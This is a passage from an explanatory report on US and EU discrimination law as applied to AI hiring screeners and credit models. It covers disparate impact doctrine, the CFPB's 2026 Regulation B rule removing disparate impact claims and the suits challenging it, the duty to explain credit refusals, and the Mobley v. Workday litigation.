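The ruling concerned a credit agency, not an employer or a language model, but its reasoning seems to extend to a vendor whose résumé scores largely determine who gets an interview. Whether an employer "draws strongly" on a score depends on what its recruiters do, so evidence about how people follow a model's advice could matter in court.

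### Intent and effect in US law

US anti-discrimination law recognises two main kinds of claim. *Disparate treatment* means intentionally treating someone worse because of a protected trait, such as race or sex. A lender that used an applicant's sex to decide on a loan could face this claim. *Disparate impact* means using a practice that looks neutral but disadvantages a protected group without adequate justification, and the applicant doesn't have to prove intent.

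Suppose a screener has learned from old hiring files to mark down applicants with career breaks, and this excludes more women than men. In a disparate impact case, the women must first show the disparity and connect it to the practice. The employer can then defend the practice as necessary for the job. The women can still win if another method would serve the employer's needs with less disparity. Fine-tuning makes this last step important because a firm can train many versions of a model and may find one that is just as accurate with less disparity.

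Disparate impact is especially relevant to fine-tuned models because these models can learn a proxy nobody intended them to use. The doctrine comes from *Griggs v. Duke Power*, a 1971 Supreme Court employment case, and Congress wrote the burdens of proof for employment cases into law in 1991. An April 2025 executive order told federal agencies to eliminate disparate impact from their guidance, regulations and enforcement. Agencies can't repeal the 1991 law, however, and applicants can still sue employers themselves.

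### The new rule on credit

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) enforces the Equal Credit Opportunity Act through a set of lending rules called Regulation B. From 1977, these rules recognised claims based on a practice's effects. On 21 July 2026, CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) removed that provision, on the ground that the Act does not authorise such claims.

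The CFPB mainly argues that disparate impact claims conflict with the Act's wording, which prohibits discrimination "on the basis of" protected traits. According to the law firm Winthrop's *CFPB Finalizes Rule to Eliminate Disparate Impact from Regulation B*, the agency also relied on the fact that the Supreme Court has not allowed such claims under every anti-discrimination law. The CFPB also decided that matching the statute mattered more than any reliance people had placed on the old rule. The accounting firm KPMG notes that the rule carries out several executive orders, including the April 2025 order on disparate impact.

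The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group representing the plaintiffs in a lawsuit against the rule, presents the critics' case in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*. It argues that Congress modelled the Act on the approach in *Griggs*, and that reports from both houses show this. Regulators and courts then accepted disparate impact claims for about 50 years, while Congress amended the Act several times without objecting.

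The two sides draw different conclusions from a 2015 Supreme Court decision on housing, which allowed disparate impact claims when a law's text refers to the consequences of actions and such claims fit the law's purpose. The Fair Housing Act forbids making a home "otherwise" unavailable because of race. The credit law has no equivalent phrase, which supports the CFPB, but the law's history supports the agency's critics. Courts will have to decide, and since 2024 they have not had to defer to an agency's interpretation of a statute.

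The National Fair Housing Alliance sued in Washington in May 2026, arguing that the rule conflicts with the Act and that the CFPB didn't properly respond to public comments. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) announced a second suit on 29 October, by the National Urban League and an association of community developers in Massachusetts. Both suits are under way, and the rule remains in force as of early December 2026.

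Disparate treatment is still illegal, and so is using a neutral detail as a proxy if a lender designed or applied it intending to disadvantage a group. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, a law firm's guide for lenders, warns that the Fair Housing Act and state laws may still impose liability for disparate impact. The Fair Housing Act covers mortgages and home equity loans, though the federal housing department has proposed repealing its rules on disparate impact. For credit cards, car loans and personal loans, borrowers depend mainly on state law. NCLC lists California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York among the states with strong laws.

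The new Regulation B makes the most difference when a model uses a proxy that the lender didn't intend. Suppose a model fine-tuned on repayment records learns to use a detail that stands in for ethnicity, and the lender doesn't know. Under the new rule, a borrower refused a credit card would have no claim without proof of intent. If an audit then reveals the proxy and the lender keeps using it, a borrower could argue that the use has become intentional, but the lender's knowledge of the effect doesn't by itself show that the lender wants it. The rule could also discourage lenders from testing, since a test that finds a disparity creates evidence against them and Regulation B no longer requires them to justify that disparity.

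### The duty to give reasons

The CFPB left the duty to explain refusals unchanged. Under section 1002.9 of Regulation B, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant the specific, principal reasons or say how to get them. Citing internal policy or a failure to reach the required score isn't enough.

The regulation makes no exception for language models. A lender that can't establish why its model refused someone can't reliably comply, and a plausible explanation written by that model or another may be false. The duty to give reasons also offers only limited protection against discrimination, because an applicant who is told the true reason, such as "insufficient length of employment", can't tell from it whether the same criterion excludes far more women than men.

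Employers have no comparable general duty under federal law to explain a rejection, so an applicant whom a screener ranked too low may receive only a standard email or nothing. The EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of an AI system's role in certain high-risk decisions, including hiring and credit.

### *Mobley v. Workday*

The leading US case on responsibility for hiring software concerns Workday, which sells recruitment software to employers. Derek Mobley alleges that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday's screening features and been rejected every time. He is suing Workday, rather than the employers, for discrimination by race, age and disability.

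Federal employment law mainly regulates employers. Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025) explains that the plaintiff, Mobley, argues that Workday acted as the employers' agent, rather than as his prospective employer, because they used its software to do part of their hiring. In July 2024, the federal court in northern California allowed the case to proceed on that theory.

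In May 2025 the court let people aged 40 and over join the age claim. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) describes the legal test at that stage as a "low bar". The court found that Mobley had sufficiently alleged a common policy of using Workday's system to "score, sort, rank, or screen applicants". More than 15,000 people have since joined.

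In June 2026 the judge again refused to dismiss claims against Workday, as Sellers (2026) reported in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*. In ruling on a motion to dismiss, a court decides only whether the plaintiffs' allegations would support a legal claim if they were true. The law firm Duane Morris called the decision significant but noted that it was not a final ruling on the merits. The plaintiffs were seeking a class action by September, according to Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026).

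Workday responded on 10 November 2026 with two filings, which the news site Bot Mutiny summarises in *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). One opposes class actions over race, sex, age and disability, which Workday says could include millions of applicants. The other asks the court to break up the existing group of applicants claiming age discrimination. Workday argues that it made none of the hiring decisions, because each customer chooses which features to use and how to configure them, and the customer's recruiters decide whom to reject. It concludes that the court could only judge job by job whether Workday acted as an agent.

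SCHUFA made a similar argument about its customers. The laws differ, so the European ruling doesn't bind the American court or indicate how it will rule, but both cases raise the question of how much a customer's decision depends on a supplier's score. Wilson and colleagues' experiment suggests that a recruiter can make the final choice and still largely follow the software. It can't show what happened at Workday's customers, whose recruiters may have ignored the scores or never switched them on.

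Workday also says there is no evidence that its AI features scored most of the 15,000 people. The plaintiffs' statements describe rejection or silence from 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This makes rejection alone weaker evidence against the software, but it does not show that the software is harmless. Rejection is common, and people who join a lawsuit over rejections are not a random sample of applicants. A proper test would compare the rejection rates of similar applicants with and without the software.

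The plaintiffs may lack the data for such a test. Workday says that their expert did not analyse age, because the records Workday had to hand over contain no ages, and gave no opinion on what caused the rejections. Firms often avoid collecting data on protected traits to prevent discrimination, but this also makes discrimination harder to detect. Jobindex stopped asking new users for their age and gender in 2021, so Kaya and Bogers had to infer many people's gender from their first names. They could not have inferred age from names with any confidence.

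It is also unclear whether the case involves language models. The three disputed features compare résumés with job postings, measure how well applications match a vacancy, and find past applicants for recruiters. Workday says that two companies built them and trained them on different data, but Bot Mutiny's account of the filings does not identify the type of model. Mobley's earliest applications predate today's general-purpose language models. The case could therefore establish who is legally responsible for a screening tool without producing any evidence about fine-tuning.

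No court has yet decided whether Workday's software discriminated against anyone or whether Workday is legally responsible for its customers' rejections. The judge will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.
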